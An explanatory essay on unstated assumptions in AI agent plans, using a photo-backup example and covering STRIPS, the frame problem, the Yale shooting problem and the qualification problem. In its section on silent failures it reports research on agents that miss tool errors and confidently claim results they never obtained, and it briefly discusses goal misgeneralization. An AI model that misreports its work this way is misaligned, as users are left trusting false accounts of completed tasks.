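# Unstated assumptions in the plans of AI agents

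## Plans, preconditions and what is left unsaid

An AI agent is a system that observes some part of the world and takes actions to reach a goal. When the goal takes several steps, the agent usually follows a plan. Every plan works only under certain conditions, and the planner writes down a few of these and leaves out many more. If an omitted condition is false, the plan can fail, and the agent may never find out. Researchers in logic-based AI have worked on this since 1969, when they posed the frame problem (how to represent what an action leaves unchanged). Since 1977 they have also worked on the qualification problem (nobody can list all the conditions for an action to succeed). Language-model agents, which act through command lines, files and web services, now face the same problem in ordinary office work.

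### The parts of a plan

The basic vocabulary comes from automated planning. A state is a description of the world at one moment. In the textbook lecture slides *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, Nau (2025) writes a state as a list of variables with their values. For example, loc(r1) = d1 means that robot r1 is at loading dock d1, and cargo(r1) = nil means that the robot carries nothing. A property that can change over time, such as the robot's location, is called a fluent. An action changes the state. Its description contains preconditions, which must hold before the agent uses it, and effects, the new values it produces. To take a container, the robot must be carrying nothing and must be at the same dock as the container. The effect is that the container is on the robot.

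A plan is a sequence of actions ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩. The function γ(s, a) gives the state that the model predicts after action a in state s, and it is undefined if the preconditions of a do not hold in s. The plan solves a problem with initial state s₀ if every state in the sequence s₁ = γ(s₀, a₁), s₂ = γ(s₁, a₂), …, sₙ = γ(sₙ₋₁, aₙ) is defined and sₙ satisfies the goal.

Everything in that definition concerns the model. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) introduced an early and much-copied planning program for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Nilsson and Fikes told readers to distinguish an "operator", which the planner applies to a description of the world, from the separate routine that moves the robot. A plan can therefore be correct in the model and still fail when the robot carries it out. Classical planning also assumes that nothing happens except through a single agent's actions,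 that every action has a certain outcome, and that the agent can observe everything. Nau grants that most real environments violate these assumptions, and the resulting errors are tolerable as long as they are rare and mild.

Many agents do not plan in this way. They follow a policy, a rule, often learned, that maps an agent's observations to its actions. A learned policy depends on its training distribution, which is the range of situations the agent meets in training and how often each occurs. It need not contain a list of preconditions. A language-model agent is a mixed case, since it may write out a plan, but a learned policy produces the words and chooses the commands.

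### A folder, a copy and a deletion

Suppose a user tells an agent to copy a folder of photographs to a backup disk and then delete the original. The disk normally appears on the computer under the path /media/backup. The two actions might look like this:

```
copy(photos, backup)
  preconditions: the folder "photos" exists
                 the directory /media/backup exists
                 the agent has permission to write there
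  effect:        a copy of "photos" is on the backup disk

delete(photos)
  preconditions: the folder "photos" exists
                 the agent has permission to delete it
                 a copy of "photos" is on the backup disk
  effect:        the original folder is gone
```

The plan is correct by the definition above, because copying produces the condition that deleting requires. But it also depends on much that is not in the list.

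One such condition is that the disk is mounted, meaning that the operating system has attached it to the path. According to Debian's *mount* manual page, mounting a disk on a directory hides whatever the directory held before and makes the same path refer to the disk. Without the disk, /media/backup is an ordinary directory on the computer's main drive, and copying programs will still write to it. Korb (2018), in *Ensuring that rsync doesn't try to write to an unmounted drive*, explained to a user that the widely used program rsync treats an unmounted disk as an empty directory. In Launchpad's *simple-backup writes into /media/ if disk not found*, a bug report about a backup program, another user describes discovering from a flood of errors that the day's backup had gone into the plain directory and filled the main drive. In the invented example the result is worse, because the agent then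 deletes the original. The only remaining copy is on the main drive, whose failure the backup was meant to protect against, and the next time someone mounts the backup disk, that copy will be hidden.

The plan also assumes that the copy has finished. A program writing a file can receive a success code before the data has reached the disk, and on some file systems an error appears only during a later operation. The Linux manual's *write(2)* page gives one way to be sure, which is to call fsync after writing all the data. The plan also assumes that the path refers to the same folder at deletion as it did at copying. If another program has since moved the photographs and put a new folder under the old name, the agent will delete pictures in the new folder that were never copied.

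### Two tests for a background assumption

A background assumption is a condition that the agent neither states as a premise nor checks, even though the plan would fail if it were false. For example, an agent that plans to write a file to a disk may assume that the disk is mounted without saying so or checking.

Without the omission test, the existence of the photographs folder would count as a background assumption, even though it is an explicit precondition and the agent will stop if the folder is missing. Without the dependence test, every fact that the agent never considers would count, including an endless number that could not explain any failure, such as the colour of the disk's case and the price of copper.

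The results of both tests vary with the plan and the agent. If the user only wants the pictures to survive and keeps another set elsewhere, the condition that the disk is mounted fails the dependence test. If the agent lists the mounted disks before it copies anything, the same condition fails the omission test. An assumption may also be true when someone writes a program and false some years later. According to a biographical page from Middlesex University, the computer scientist Meir Lehman named this tendency the software uncertainty principle in 1988.

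Checking a condition usually leaves a smaller assumption in its place. The user who wrote to Korb had a script that looked for a subdirectory named "snapshot" on the backup disk and stopped if it was missing. Korb judged the check sound as long as nobody created the subdirectory by hand while the disk was absent, but the script's own error message recommended creating it by hand. A user who did so while the disk was absent would have disabled the check for good, because the subdirectory would then exist with or without the disk. The result of a sound check can also become outdated before it is used. *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition*, an entry in the standard CWE catalogue of software weaknesses, describes programs that check a resource and then use it after its state has changed.

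In the philosophy of language, John Searle had earlier used the phrase "background assumption" for what speakers take for granted without saying so. A customer who orders a steak with fried potatoes does not add that the steak must not arrive encased in concrete. *The limits of expressibility* (Recanati, 2002) sets out Searle's argument that every utterance has indefinitely many such assumptions, and that stating one brings in others, which a hearer needs to understand the added words. Searle was asking what an order means, whereas a planner asks whether a plan will work, so the argument does not automatically apply to plans. But the backup script has the same structure, since each added check relies on further assumptions. This is less of a problem in planning, because each check can replace a likely failure with a much less likely one. Disks often come unmounted, but people seldom create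 stray directories on an empty mount point unless an error message suggests it.

### Where an assumption can sit

The same condition can be missing from an agent's plan for quite different reasons. It may follow from a default rule, the agent's model may lack the vocabulary to express it, or it may be implicit in a learned policy.

A default is a conclusion that an agent draws unless it has evidence against it. In STRIPS, the description of an action names only the relations that the action affects, and the program carries all the others forward as still true by default. Nilsson and Fikes designed it this way to avoid writing a separate axiom for everything that each action leaves alone, such as the positions of all the objects in a room when the robot moves. If the backup agent's model includes a fluent mounted(backup) that is true at the start, and nothing in the description of copying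 changes it, it remains true in the model even if someone pulls out the cable halfway through. No one wrote "the disk stays mounted during the copy", but the rule that produces this belief is in the program, where an engineer or a suitably built agent can find it and make an exception.

If mounted(backup) is removed from the model, leaving only folders and paths, the model's state is the same whether or not the disk is attached, because the directory /media/backup exists either way. The agent cannot check or doubt that the disk is mounted, because it has no way to express that condition. Designers of planning models accept such gaps on purpose. In one of Nau's examples, a service robot's action for going from a room to the hall requires only that the two places be adjacent, and ignores the door between them. The list of things that can go wrong then includes a locked door. Leaving out detail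 keeps planning manageable, but Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2014) complained that models of preconditions and effects "are often too abstract to be of great use to actors", meaning the systems that carry out the plans. New evidence can overturn a default, but if the model has no term for a condition, somebody has to add one.

Nau (2025) observes in *Acting, Planning, and Learning* that hand-written models are costly and "sensitive to original assumptions". Learning is one response, but it does not remove the assumptions and can make them harder to find. Suppose an agent trains on thousands of backup tasks, and the disk is mounted in every one. Checking the mount takes an extra step and never improves the result, so training favours a policy that copies and deletes without checking. That policy behaves as if it assumed the disk was mounted, but it contains no written premise that someone could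 read. The assumption is an observer's description of how the behaviour fits the training distribution, and the direct way to discover it is to unmount the disk and see what the agent does.

Most language-model agents could explain what a mount point is, but they often lack any step that prompts them to check whether a plan's preconditions hold. *ACCORD* (2026), a study of how such agents gather information before acting, describes an agent instructed to delete a payment card across several applications. It deleted the card from one and never checked whether the others had one stored. The researchers also examined small samples of failures by hand. The agent had acted before obtaining information it needed in 11 of 30 failures on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday applications, and in 8 of 30 on ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks in text.

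### Loud and silent failure

The action descriptions above omit two background assumptions, that the backup disk has free space and that it is mounted. If the disk is full, the copying program returns an error, and an agent that reads it can stop before the deletion. This is a loud failure. If the disk is not mounted and the main drive has room, the program reports success. This is a silent failure, meaning one that produces no signal the agent notices, so the agent carries on as if the step had worked. Only the silent failure harmed the user, because the agent went ahead with the deletion when there was no copy on the backup disk.

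*SIMMER* (2026), a benchmark built around cooking tasks, makes a similar distinction. If an agent tries to chop without holding a knife, it violates a precondition and the simulator blocks the action. If it forgets the baking powder, it can still mix and bake, but the cake does not rise. Designers often count on errors being blocked, as in the first case. *Agentic AI for Remote Sensing* (2026) describes rarely stated assumptions behind many current agents, including that actions are reversible and that mistakes show up near the step that caused them. Deleting the photographs is a counterexample to the first assumption, and the unmounted disk to the second.

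Web services provide clearer examples than disks. In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) queried a commercial search service for people with the seniority "vp" at companies in the size range "51,200" and got 28,417 results. With a hyphen instead of the comma in the range, the service returned 160,884 results, the same number as with no size filter. With "vice_president" instead of "vp", it returned none. Every response had the same success code and no error field, so an agent could not tell a query with no matches from one the service had processed incorrectly.

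*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measures how much an explicit error helps agents notice a tool fault. Kraishan ran six language models through 1,920 trials on 24 multi-step tasks and injected faults into the tools they used. Some faults produced an explicit error, such as a timeout, and others returned a wrong value in the right format. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8% with a plausible wrong value. The second figure overstates their ability to detect wrong values, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault. Prompting the agent to check each result made no difference to detection. The gap between the two kinds of fault is more interesting than the exact percentages, which may be out of date because the models, among them Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, were well behind the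 strongest of late 2026.

An agent can miss a failure even when it receives an error message. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes an agent whose shell command failed because permission was denied. The agent missed the error and went on issuing commands that depended on the change the failed command was meant to make. An agent can also leave its user unaware of a failure. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that between 6% and 26% of runs with a faulty tool ended with the agent confidently asserting a result it had never obtained. A user who reads that the data is unavailable can look elsewhere, but one who is wrongly told that a backup is complete has no reason to check.

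These distinctions come mostly from research in which people wrote the agent's model by hand. It is an open question how well they explain the failures of present agents, whose assumptions lie largely in learned policies. It is even harder to say whether they apply to agents that seem to have the wrong goal. In goal misgeneralization, an agent whose training rewarded the intended goal competently pursues an unintended one in new situations. Suppose the trained backup agent deletes the photographs while the disk is unmounted. It may have been trying to keep them safe on the false assumption that the disk was there. Or training may have taught it only to issue two commands and leave an empty folder behind, which also kept the photographs safe in every training task.

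## The frame problem: assuming that everything else stays the same

A planner that copies photographs to a backup disk relies on the disk staying mounted until the copy ends, and on a great many other things not changing in the meantime. This is surprisingly hard to express in logic. McCarthy and Hayes (1969) met the difficulty in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, where they set out a formal language for a program that would act only on strategies it could prove would work. In their example, one person looks up another's telephone number and dials it, and the two are then in conversation. The proof that this would work failed because the axioms did not imply that the caller still had a telephone after looking up the number, or that the other person was still at home. They added a hypothesis to cover both points, admitted that it was "quite ad hoc",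 and named the general difficulty the frame problem.

### Effects and non-effects

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains the difficulty with two actions, painting and moving. In the situation calculus, the language McCarthy and Hayes used, do(a, s) can stand for the situation that results from action a in situation s. The effects of the two actions are then:

```
Colour(x, c, do(paint(x, c), s))
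Position(x, p, do(move(x, p), s))
```

Suppose that object A is red and in the house. An agent paints it blue, which leads to situation s₁, and then moves it to the garden, which leads to s₂. The painting axiom implies that A is blue in s₁, and the moving axiom implies that it is in the garden in s₂. Neither implies that A is still blue in s₂, because the painting axiom covers only the situation right after painting and the moving axiom does not mention colour. In classical logic, a conclusion follows only if it is true in every case that satisfies the axioms, and these axioms allow a world where objects turn green on the way to the garden.

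The obvious remedy is to write down the non-effects as well. Sentences that do this are frame axioms:

```
Colour(x, c, s)   →  Colour(x, c, do(move(x, p), s))
Position(x, p, s) →  Position(x, p, do(paint(x, c), s))
```

With these two additions the agent can prove that A ends up blue and in the garden. But most actions leave most properties alone, so a model with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N frame axioms. If there are 100 actions and 500 properties, and each action changes three properties, the designer writes 300 effect axioms and 49,700 frame axioms. Each extra property adds about a hundred more axioms. In their lecture slides, Brachman and Levesque (2005) include the election of a new Prime Minister of Canada among the events that do not affect an object's colour. They put the total number of frame axioms at about twice the number of actions times the number of fluents,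 because the axioms must cover both true facts that stay true and false facts that stay false.

The philosopher Dennett points out in *Cognitive Wheels* that a single law meant to save work, such as "if anything is blue, it stays blue", is false once the model includes an action for painting things red.

### A rule with exceptions nobody has listed

The designer wants to write a rule that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. This default is called the common sense law of inertia, and it has an open-ended set of exceptions. Classical logic cannot express such a rule because it is monotonic, which means that any conclusion that follows from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added.

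Suppose the designer writes that an object's colour changes only when somebody paints it. Later she realises that an agent might move an object into a pot of paint. If she adds this as a new axiom, the old one still implies that moving an object preserves its colour, so the two contradict each other. She could instead write that colours persist "unless something exceptional happens", but then the agent could not draw any conclusion until it had proved that nothing exceptional had happened.

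Researchers responded with nonmonotonic logics, in which a new premise can cancel an earlier conclusion. Three of them appeared in 1980, and many people assumed that it would be easy to apply them to inertia.

### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, put that assumption to the test at Yale University. In their story a man is alive at the start, in situation S₀. Someone loads a gun (S₁), waits (S₂) and shoots the man (S₃). The axioms are:

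- The man is alive in S₀.
- After loading, the gun is loaded.
- If the gun is loaded when someone shoots, the man is dead afterwards, and the shot counts as an exception to his staying alive.
- Every fact that is true before an event is true after it, unless the event is an exception for that fact.

The default is to assume no more exceptions than necessary. John McCarthy called these exceptions abnormalities and his method for minimizing them circumscription. A minimal model is a complete course of events that satisfies the axioms and has a set of exceptions from which none can be dropped. At least one exception is unavoidable here. If everything persists up to S₂, the man is alive and the gun is loaded, so the shot has to be an exception.

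Working forwards in time gives the expected result. Nothing forces an exception during loading or waiting, so in S₂ the man is still alive and the gun is still loaded, and the shot kills him. But we can also work backwards from the shot. Nothing has yet forced an exception there, so we can assume there is none. By the third axiom, the gun then cannot have been loaded in S₂. It was loaded in S₁, so it must have stopped being loaded during the wait, which is an exception, and the man survives.

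| Situation | Expected model | Unexpected model |
|---|---|---|
| S₀, start | alive | alive |
| S₁, after loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| S₂, after waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| S₃, after shooting | dead | alive |
| The one exception | being alive does not survive the shot | being loaded does not survive the wait |

Each model has one exception, and removing it would violate an axiom, so both models are minimal. A conclusion follows only if it is true in every minimal model, so all we can conclude about the man in S₃ is that he is either alive or dead.

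One repair, which Hanks and McDermott credit to Yoav Shoham, is to prefer models in which exceptions occur as late as possible. This selects the expected model, because the shot comes after the wait. But the preference is not a general principle, since Hanks and McDermott remark that if several years had passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to think the gun was no longer loaded. They also complained that the preference alone now produced the expected answer, and that writing it into a logic afterwards explained nothing. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, describes another ground for choosing the expected model, which is that the shot gives some reason to think the man has died, while nothing in the story gives a reason to think the gun has been unloaded.

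Hanks and McDermott found the same two outcomes when they restated the example in Raymond Reiter's default logic, and many readers concluded that defaults could not solve the frame problem. Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, argues that this conclusion went too far. In 1980 Reiter had proposed a specific rule, the frame default, which concludes that a property still holds after an action if it held before and the conclusion is consistent. The restated example used exception markers instead, so it did not test that rule. Researchers later combined the frame default with logic programs, which describe effects with one-way rules. From a loaded gun and a shot, such a program derives that the man is dead. The unexpected model depends on reasoning in reverse, from the man's survival to an unloaded gun, and the program has no rule for that step. The gun therefore stays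 loaded through the wait, and the man dies.

### Reiter's successor state axiom

In 1991 Reiter published a different solution, one that needs no defaults and stays within classical logic. Lifschitz illustrates the idea behind it with people in a room. If the only relevant action is entering, then anyone who is in the room now and was not there before must have entered. In general, the designer takes each fluent F and collects every circumstance in which an action makes it true, written γ⁺, and every circumstance in which an action makes it false, written γ⁻. One sentence then covers the fluent completely:

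F(x, do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(x, a, s) ∨ [ F(x, s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(x, a, s) ]

This is a successor state axiom. After action a, the fluent is true if and only if the action made it true, or it was true already and the action did not make it false. For colour the axiom is:

Colour(x, c, do(a, s)) ↔ a = paint(x, c) ∨ [ Colour(x, c, s) ∧ ¬∃c′ (c′ ≠ c ∧ a = paint(x, c′)) ]

In the earlier example, A is blue in s₁ and the next action is a move. A move does not paint A another colour, so A is still blue in s₂. The model with 500 properties now needs 500 such axioms instead of almost 50,000. The method also gives the right answer to the Yale shooting problem. No action in that story unloads the gun, so it follows from the axiom for "loaded" that the gun is still loaded after the wait.

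The double arrow is correct only if γ⁺ and γ⁻ together list every way the fluent can change. *Explanation Closure, Action Closure*, a paper on this family of methods, calls this requirement the Generalized Completeness Assumption. Lormand writes that Reiter avoids a huge number of axioms by using "hugely and implausibly bold" ones, which presuppose that all the possible causes of a change are known, or all the events that actually occur.

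The backup disk shows what can go wrong. A natural axiom for it would be:

mounted(d, do(a, s)) ↔ a = mount(d) ∨ [ mounted(d, s) ∧ a ≠ unmount(d) ]

An agent can use this axiom to prove that the disk is still mounted after the copy, because copying is not unmounting. The proof remains valid even if someone pulls out the cable halfway through. The axiom's double arrow contains the assumption that nobody will do this, and the designer may not have noticed making it. She can't correct it by adding a sentence about cables, because that sentence would contradict the axiom, so she has to rewrite the axiom. If she had used a default instead, the new information would have overridden it.

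*From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (Thielscher, 1999) separates the representational frame problem, which successor state axioms solve, from an inferential one, which concerns computing time. A short description of what persists does not by itself make the reasoning fast. A program that computes the complete state of the world after each action may still have to apply the axiom for each of the 500 properties, nearly all of which have stayed the same.

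### The spoon in the teacup

Suppose a robot takes a teacup with a spoon in it out of a cupboard. The spoon moves too, although the description of the action mentions only the cup. Working out such indirect effects is the ramification problem. Reiter's kind of solution, which uses successor state axioms, is not straightforward to extend to them. A designer has to include "someone moves the cup that the spoon is in" among the causes of a change in the spoon's position, then do the same for the tray under the cup and the trolley under the tray. It is more natural to state once that things move with their containers and let the consequences follow. Lifschitz reports that the frame default proved useful for this in the RCS Advisor, a program for checking whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre in space when parts of its control system had failed. Its designers described only the direct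 effect of flipping a switch, and the indirect effects followed from other rules about the system.

The older STRIPS rule, which carries forward everything that an action's description does not mention, gives the wrong result for the spoon. In a similar case from Dennett, he carries a plate of turkey from the kitchen to a table, and under that rule the turkey stays in the kitchen. In his best-known example, a robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 had that fact in its memory but never concluded that the bomb would come along.

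A robot could avoid R1's mistake by checking all its beliefs after every action, but this would take far too long if it had many beliefs. Most symbolic AI programs instead use what Drew McDermott in 1987 called the "sleeping dog" strategy. The program updates the parts of its model that an action is known to affect and does not examine the rest. After taking out the cup, the robot updates the position of the cup and the contents of the cupboard. It does not check whether a spoon came out with the cup, because its goal does not involve a spoon. If one did come out and a later goal requires it, the robot will look in the cupboard, because nothing signalled that its belief about the spoon's location had become false.

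### Which beliefs to reconsider

Philosophers thought the frame problem was about more than logic. Dennett in 1978 and Jerry Fodor in 1983 asked how an agent with many beliefs can tell which of them to reconsider when it acts. This epistemological frame problem concerns how an agent could know that it had revised every belief that needed revising. Only then could it safely assume that the rest of the world was unchanged.

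Dennett's story continues with two improved robots. The designers build R1D1 to deduce the side effects of its plans. It has just proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about how many times the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes. The next robot, R2D1, sorts implications into relevant and irrelevant ones. It is still listing implications to ignore when its bomb explodes too. Sorting does not help because the robot has to consider each implication before rejecting it. Dennett calls for a system that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows".

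More knowledge would not have saved R1D1 either. Dennett imagines that it knows the exact probability of every effect of its actions. It then knows that the probability of the bomb staying on the wagon is 0.997 and that the probability of there being no live elephants in the room is 0.999996, but it still has to pick out the relevant probability from thousands of irrelevant ones before time runs out. Dennett therefore denies that the frame problem is just the old problem of induction, which asks what we may conclude about the future from past experience.

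An agent could consider only the relevant facts, but which facts are relevant depends on the task. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, the relevant fact might be that it can now fill the cup, if it is making tea, or that part of the shelf is now bare, if it is cleaning the cupboard. A designer might therefore list which facts are relevant in each context. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that this leads to a regress. To recognize a context, the program must pick out the features that identify it. To know which features those are, it must already place them in a broader context, which it also has to recognize.

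Fodor added that no one can set a limit in advance on what is relevant, because any belief may turn out to bear on any other. Chow (2013), in *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?*, gives an everyday example. The result of a football match seems unrelated to whether there is beer in a friend's fridge, until one recalls that the friend supports the winning team and drinks too much whenever it wins. Fast search does not solve this problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, a search engine can find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin" in a fraction of a second. The puzzle is how a system would work out that it should look for bananas and mandolins.

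### Fridgeons

The usual justification for inertia is that most actions leave most properties unchanged. Fodor objected in 1987 that this depends on what one counts as a property. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" at a given time if and only if his fridge is switched on at that time. Switching the fridge on or off therefore changes a property of every particle in the universe. One axiom can represent this change in logic. Fodor's objection is that most properties stay the same only under a suitable choice of predicates, and he saw no principle for making that choice. Nelson Goodman had made a similar point about induction with the predicate "grue", which applies to green things before a certain date and to blue things after it. Every green emerald examined before that date is also evidence that all emeralds are grue.

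Fridgeons are contrived, but ordinary predicates can cause the same problem. If a robot's model records where each object stands in the room, a step forward changes only one fluent, the robot's own position. If the model records each object's distance from the robot, the same step changes nearly all of the fluents, so inertia is a bad default. Whoever chooses the fluents therefore makes an assumption about what tends to persist, and the agent inherits that assumption and usually cannot question it.

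### Is it enough to be right most of the time?

McDermott replied to the philosophers that people do not solve their problem either. Beginners at chess, for example, overlook consequences they have all the information to work out. An agent with limited time should reason with shortcuts that usually work and accept some mistakes, as theorists of bounded rationality have recommended since Herbert Simon in the 1950s. Richard Samuels and Peter Carruthers defended a version of this reply, arguing that fast reasoning requires only that an agent consult a small part of what it knows on each occasion, and that rules of thumb can ensure this.

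Fodor answered that a shortcut must separate what the agent will consider from what it will leave out, and the reply does not explain how to do this. In 2000 he added that choosing the right rule of thumb for a task is itself a problem of relevance, so the regress starts again. Chow finds this second argument weak, since a few superficial cues could trigger a rule of thumb without any deliberation, or the rule could be built in. But he accepts the first argument, because a rule of thumb can limit how much an agent considers without explaining why people so often consider the right things. When an AI program succeeds with such rules, its programmers have already decided what is relevant.

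Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, concede that their theory of relevance does not solve Fodor's version of the frame problem, which they call "the loosest and grandest reinterpretation of all". But they argue that the problem, as he defined it, should not be taken too seriously.

An engineer can accept a boundary that is sometimes wrong, provided that mistakes are rare enough and somebody can measure how rare, but a theory of how people think needs more than the observation that they usually get it right. Even for the engineer, a convenient shortcut is a source of background assumptions.

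### What is solved, and whether neural networks are exempt

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the technical problem is "more-or-less solved". Several methods now represent concisely what an action leaves unchanged, and by 2001 they were good enough for work on the Space Shuttle. All of them start from a model in which somebody has chosen the fluents and the actions and described how the actions work. The wider problem is how an agent could arrive at such a model by itself, and know which part of it to use, when new kinds of situation keep turning up. Lormand reports that McDermott and Patrick Hayes protested that the philosophers' questions had no connection with the original one. They were right that a better logic would not answer those questions, but the two problems are connected. Reiter's solution depends on a complete list of causes, and the wider problem is partly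 about where such a list could come from.

It is less clear whether any of this applies to neural networks. Nobody has to write frame axioms for a network that does not store its knowledge as sentences, and robotics researchers who work without symbolic models do not face the technical problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Haselager and Van Rappard (1998) and Samuels (2010) for the view that the frame problem can still arise for networks. A system has to apply the relevant part of its knowledge to the case at hand, whatever form that knowledge takes.

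Dreyfus blamed the frame problem on the idea that minds work by manipulating representations, and expected the problem to disappear once researchers gave up that idea. He criticized early attempts to do so. In his view, Rodney Brooks's robots, which reacted directly to their surroundings, did not solve the problem because they responded only to fixed features of the environment and not to changes in what those features meant. He preferred Walter Freeman's model of the brain, in which past experience shapes a set of stable patterns of activity that classify the possible responses. But Dreyfus did not explain how such a system works out what is relevant in an unfamiliar context. Salay argues in *Why Dreyfus' Frame Problem Argument Cannot Justify Anti-Representational AI* that Dreyfus rejected representations too hastily.

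These arguments are older than large language models, and they leave room for a middle position. In training, a network learns to respond to some parts of its input and disregard others, without anyone having to write a rule for relevance. This is not guaranteed to work in situations unlike those the network has learned from, and researchers have begun to test how well it does by giving language models frame-problem tasks.

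## The qualification problem: assuming that nothing unusual is in the way

The frame problem concerns what stays the same after an action works. A planner also has to predict that the action will work, which also depends on unstated conditions. McCarthy (1977), in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, drew attention to this difficulty, which became known as the qualification problem. Winslett (1988) summarized it as the question of when it is reasonable to assume that an action will succeed.

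McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) uses the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The boat needs unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. A designer could keep adding requirements until the rule was almost impossible to apply, and a reader could still think of another. In *Reasoning About Action II*, Ginsberg and Smith quote a stranger case from the 1977 paper, in which a passing hawk drops a cow turd onto the exhaust stack of a diesel boat.

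They also credit McCarthy with the best-known example, a car that will not start because a potato is stuck in its tailpipe. The engine cannot run with its exhaust blocked. Most drivers would accept this, but they do not check the tailpipe before turning the key.

### Why a longer list does not help

The designer could add "there is no potato in the tailpipe" to the preconditions of starting the car. The agent would then have to check the tailpipe before it could conclude that the car will start, and inspect the battery cables, the wiring and the fuel tank as well. Thielscher points out in *The Qualification Problem* that the tailpipe could still become blocked while the driver is walking to the front door and sitting down, so an agent that required proof of success would never try to start the car.

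Ginsberg and Smith distinguish three reasons why an agent cannot work from a complete list of obstacles. The agent's language may be unable to express some of them. Even if it can, there may be too many to write down, and checking them all for every action under consideration may take too long. Their work addresses the last two problems, but not obstacles that the language cannot express.

McCarthy used a puzzle to show how open-ended the list is. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowboat that holds two people, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. He imagines someone answering that they should walk half a mile upstream and use a bridge. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but it doesn't rule one out. If we exclude bridges, this person suggests a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When we explain the solution, he objects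 that the boat might leak, or that a sea monster might swallow it. McCarthy wanted a way of reasoning that would dismiss all these suggestions and objections together, including ones nobody has made yet, but would still allow a bridge if the puzzle mentioned one.

### One predicate for everything unusual

McCarthy solves this by saying that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, and then assuming that nothing does unless the known facts imply otherwise. Later versions express "something prevents it" with an abnormality predicate, written Ab, which stands for any unusual obstacle, even one nobody has listed. The rule for assuming as few abnormalities as possible is called circumscription.

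McCarthy admits that the sentence about the boat, on its own, seems to mean only that a tool can be used unless it can't. He replies that it suggests making a plan to use the tool, and that circumscription then allows the agent to conclude that the plan will work.

Suppose that A(P) is a sentence containing a predicate P. The circumscription of P in A(P) is:

A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))

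Here Φ is any candidate for a narrower reading of P. A(Φ) means that the facts remain true if we replace P with Φ, and the next part means that Φ applies only to things P applies to. If both hold, P applies only to things Φ applies to.

In one of McCarthy's examples, the only facts are that A, B and C are blocks. These facts remain true if we replace "x is a block" with Φ(x), which means that x is A, B or C, so circumscription implies that there are no other blocks. If we then learn that D is a block, this Φ no longer fits the facts and the conclusion no longer follows. In another example, we know only that A or B is a block. Circumscription then implies that one of them is the only block, but not which one.

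This fits the idea of a minimal model from the Yale shooting problem. McCarthy proved that every conclusion reached by circumscription is true in all the minimal models, which here are the models where P applies to no more things than it must.

A conclusion reached by circumscription is only as good as the facts it is based on. We can rely on circumscription in a puzzle because, by convention, nothing relevant exists beyond what the text and common knowledge imply. McCarthy remarks that if six people really came up to us on a river bank with this problem, we would treat the result as a hypothesis.

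Some people had suggested giving bridges and sea monsters low probabilities instead. McCarthy answered that we usually settle on the normal interpretation before such possibilities occur to us, so we have not yet defined the set of cases to which we could assign probabilities.

### Moving a block

Thielscher applies the method to a robot that moves toy blocks around a table with a gripper. A standard model would contain this axiom:

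```
Poss(Move(r, u, v, w), s)  ↔  u ≠ w ∧ v ≠ w
                              ∧ Clear(u, s) ∧ On(u, v, s) ∧ Clear(w, s)
```

In words, robot r can move block u from v to w if and only if w is different from both u and v, block u is on v, and nothing on top of u or w is in the way. Suppose a robot called Robbie tries to move a block when all these conditions hold, and the block does not budge. The block may be stuck to the table, the gripper may have jammed, or Robbie may be low on power. Whatever the reason, the failure contradicts the axiom, because the double arrow means that the listed conditions are sufficient.

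The revised axiom keeps all these conditions and adds two terms:

```
Poss(Move(r, u, v, w), s)  ↔  (all the conditions in the first axiom)
                              ∧ ¬Ab(Movable(u), s)
                              ∧ ¬Ab(Functioning(Gripper-of(r)), s)
```

Ab(Movable(u), s) means that for some unusual reason nobody can move block u in situation s, and the other term means that the gripper is not working normally. Robbie's failure is now consistent with the axiom.

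Suppose that in the initial situation S₀, block A is on the table and both A and B are clear. The first axiom implies that Robbie can put A on B, but the second does not, because nothing rules out an abnormality. Circumscribing Ab restores the conclusion.

McCarthy's 1980 definition compares only models that agree on everything except the circumscribed predicate. A model where A is stuck and the move is impossible could therefore be minimal, because it isn't compared with the model where A is free and the move is possible. Thielscher instead uses a later form of circumscription in which the other predicates may vary along with Ab.

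The designer can now add what she knows about glue:

```
GluedToTable(x, s) → On(x, Table, s)
GluedToTable(x, s) → Ab(Movable(x), s)
```

These rules alone do not change the prediction, since the minimal models contain no glued blocks. But if Robbie learns that GluedToTable(A, S₀) is true, then Ab(Movable(A), S₀) follows, and Robbie can conclude instead that the move is impossible. The axiom about moving did not need rewriting, unlike the successor state axiom for the mounted disk.

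The copying action in the backup example could have a similar term for the assumption that nothing is abnormal about the disk. This would turn many background assumptions into a single written default. The separate conditions, such as the disk being mounted, would still be unstated unless somebody added rules linking them to the abnormality.

### How gluing a block breaks the method

Thielscher credits Lifschitz with discovering in 1987 that simple minimization goes wrong when one action creates an obstacle to another. In his example, Robbie can glue a block to the table. To do this, Robbie must have glue, the block must be clear and on the table, and nothing must be abnormal about the block, the gripper or the glue. If the action is possible, the block is glued down afterwards.

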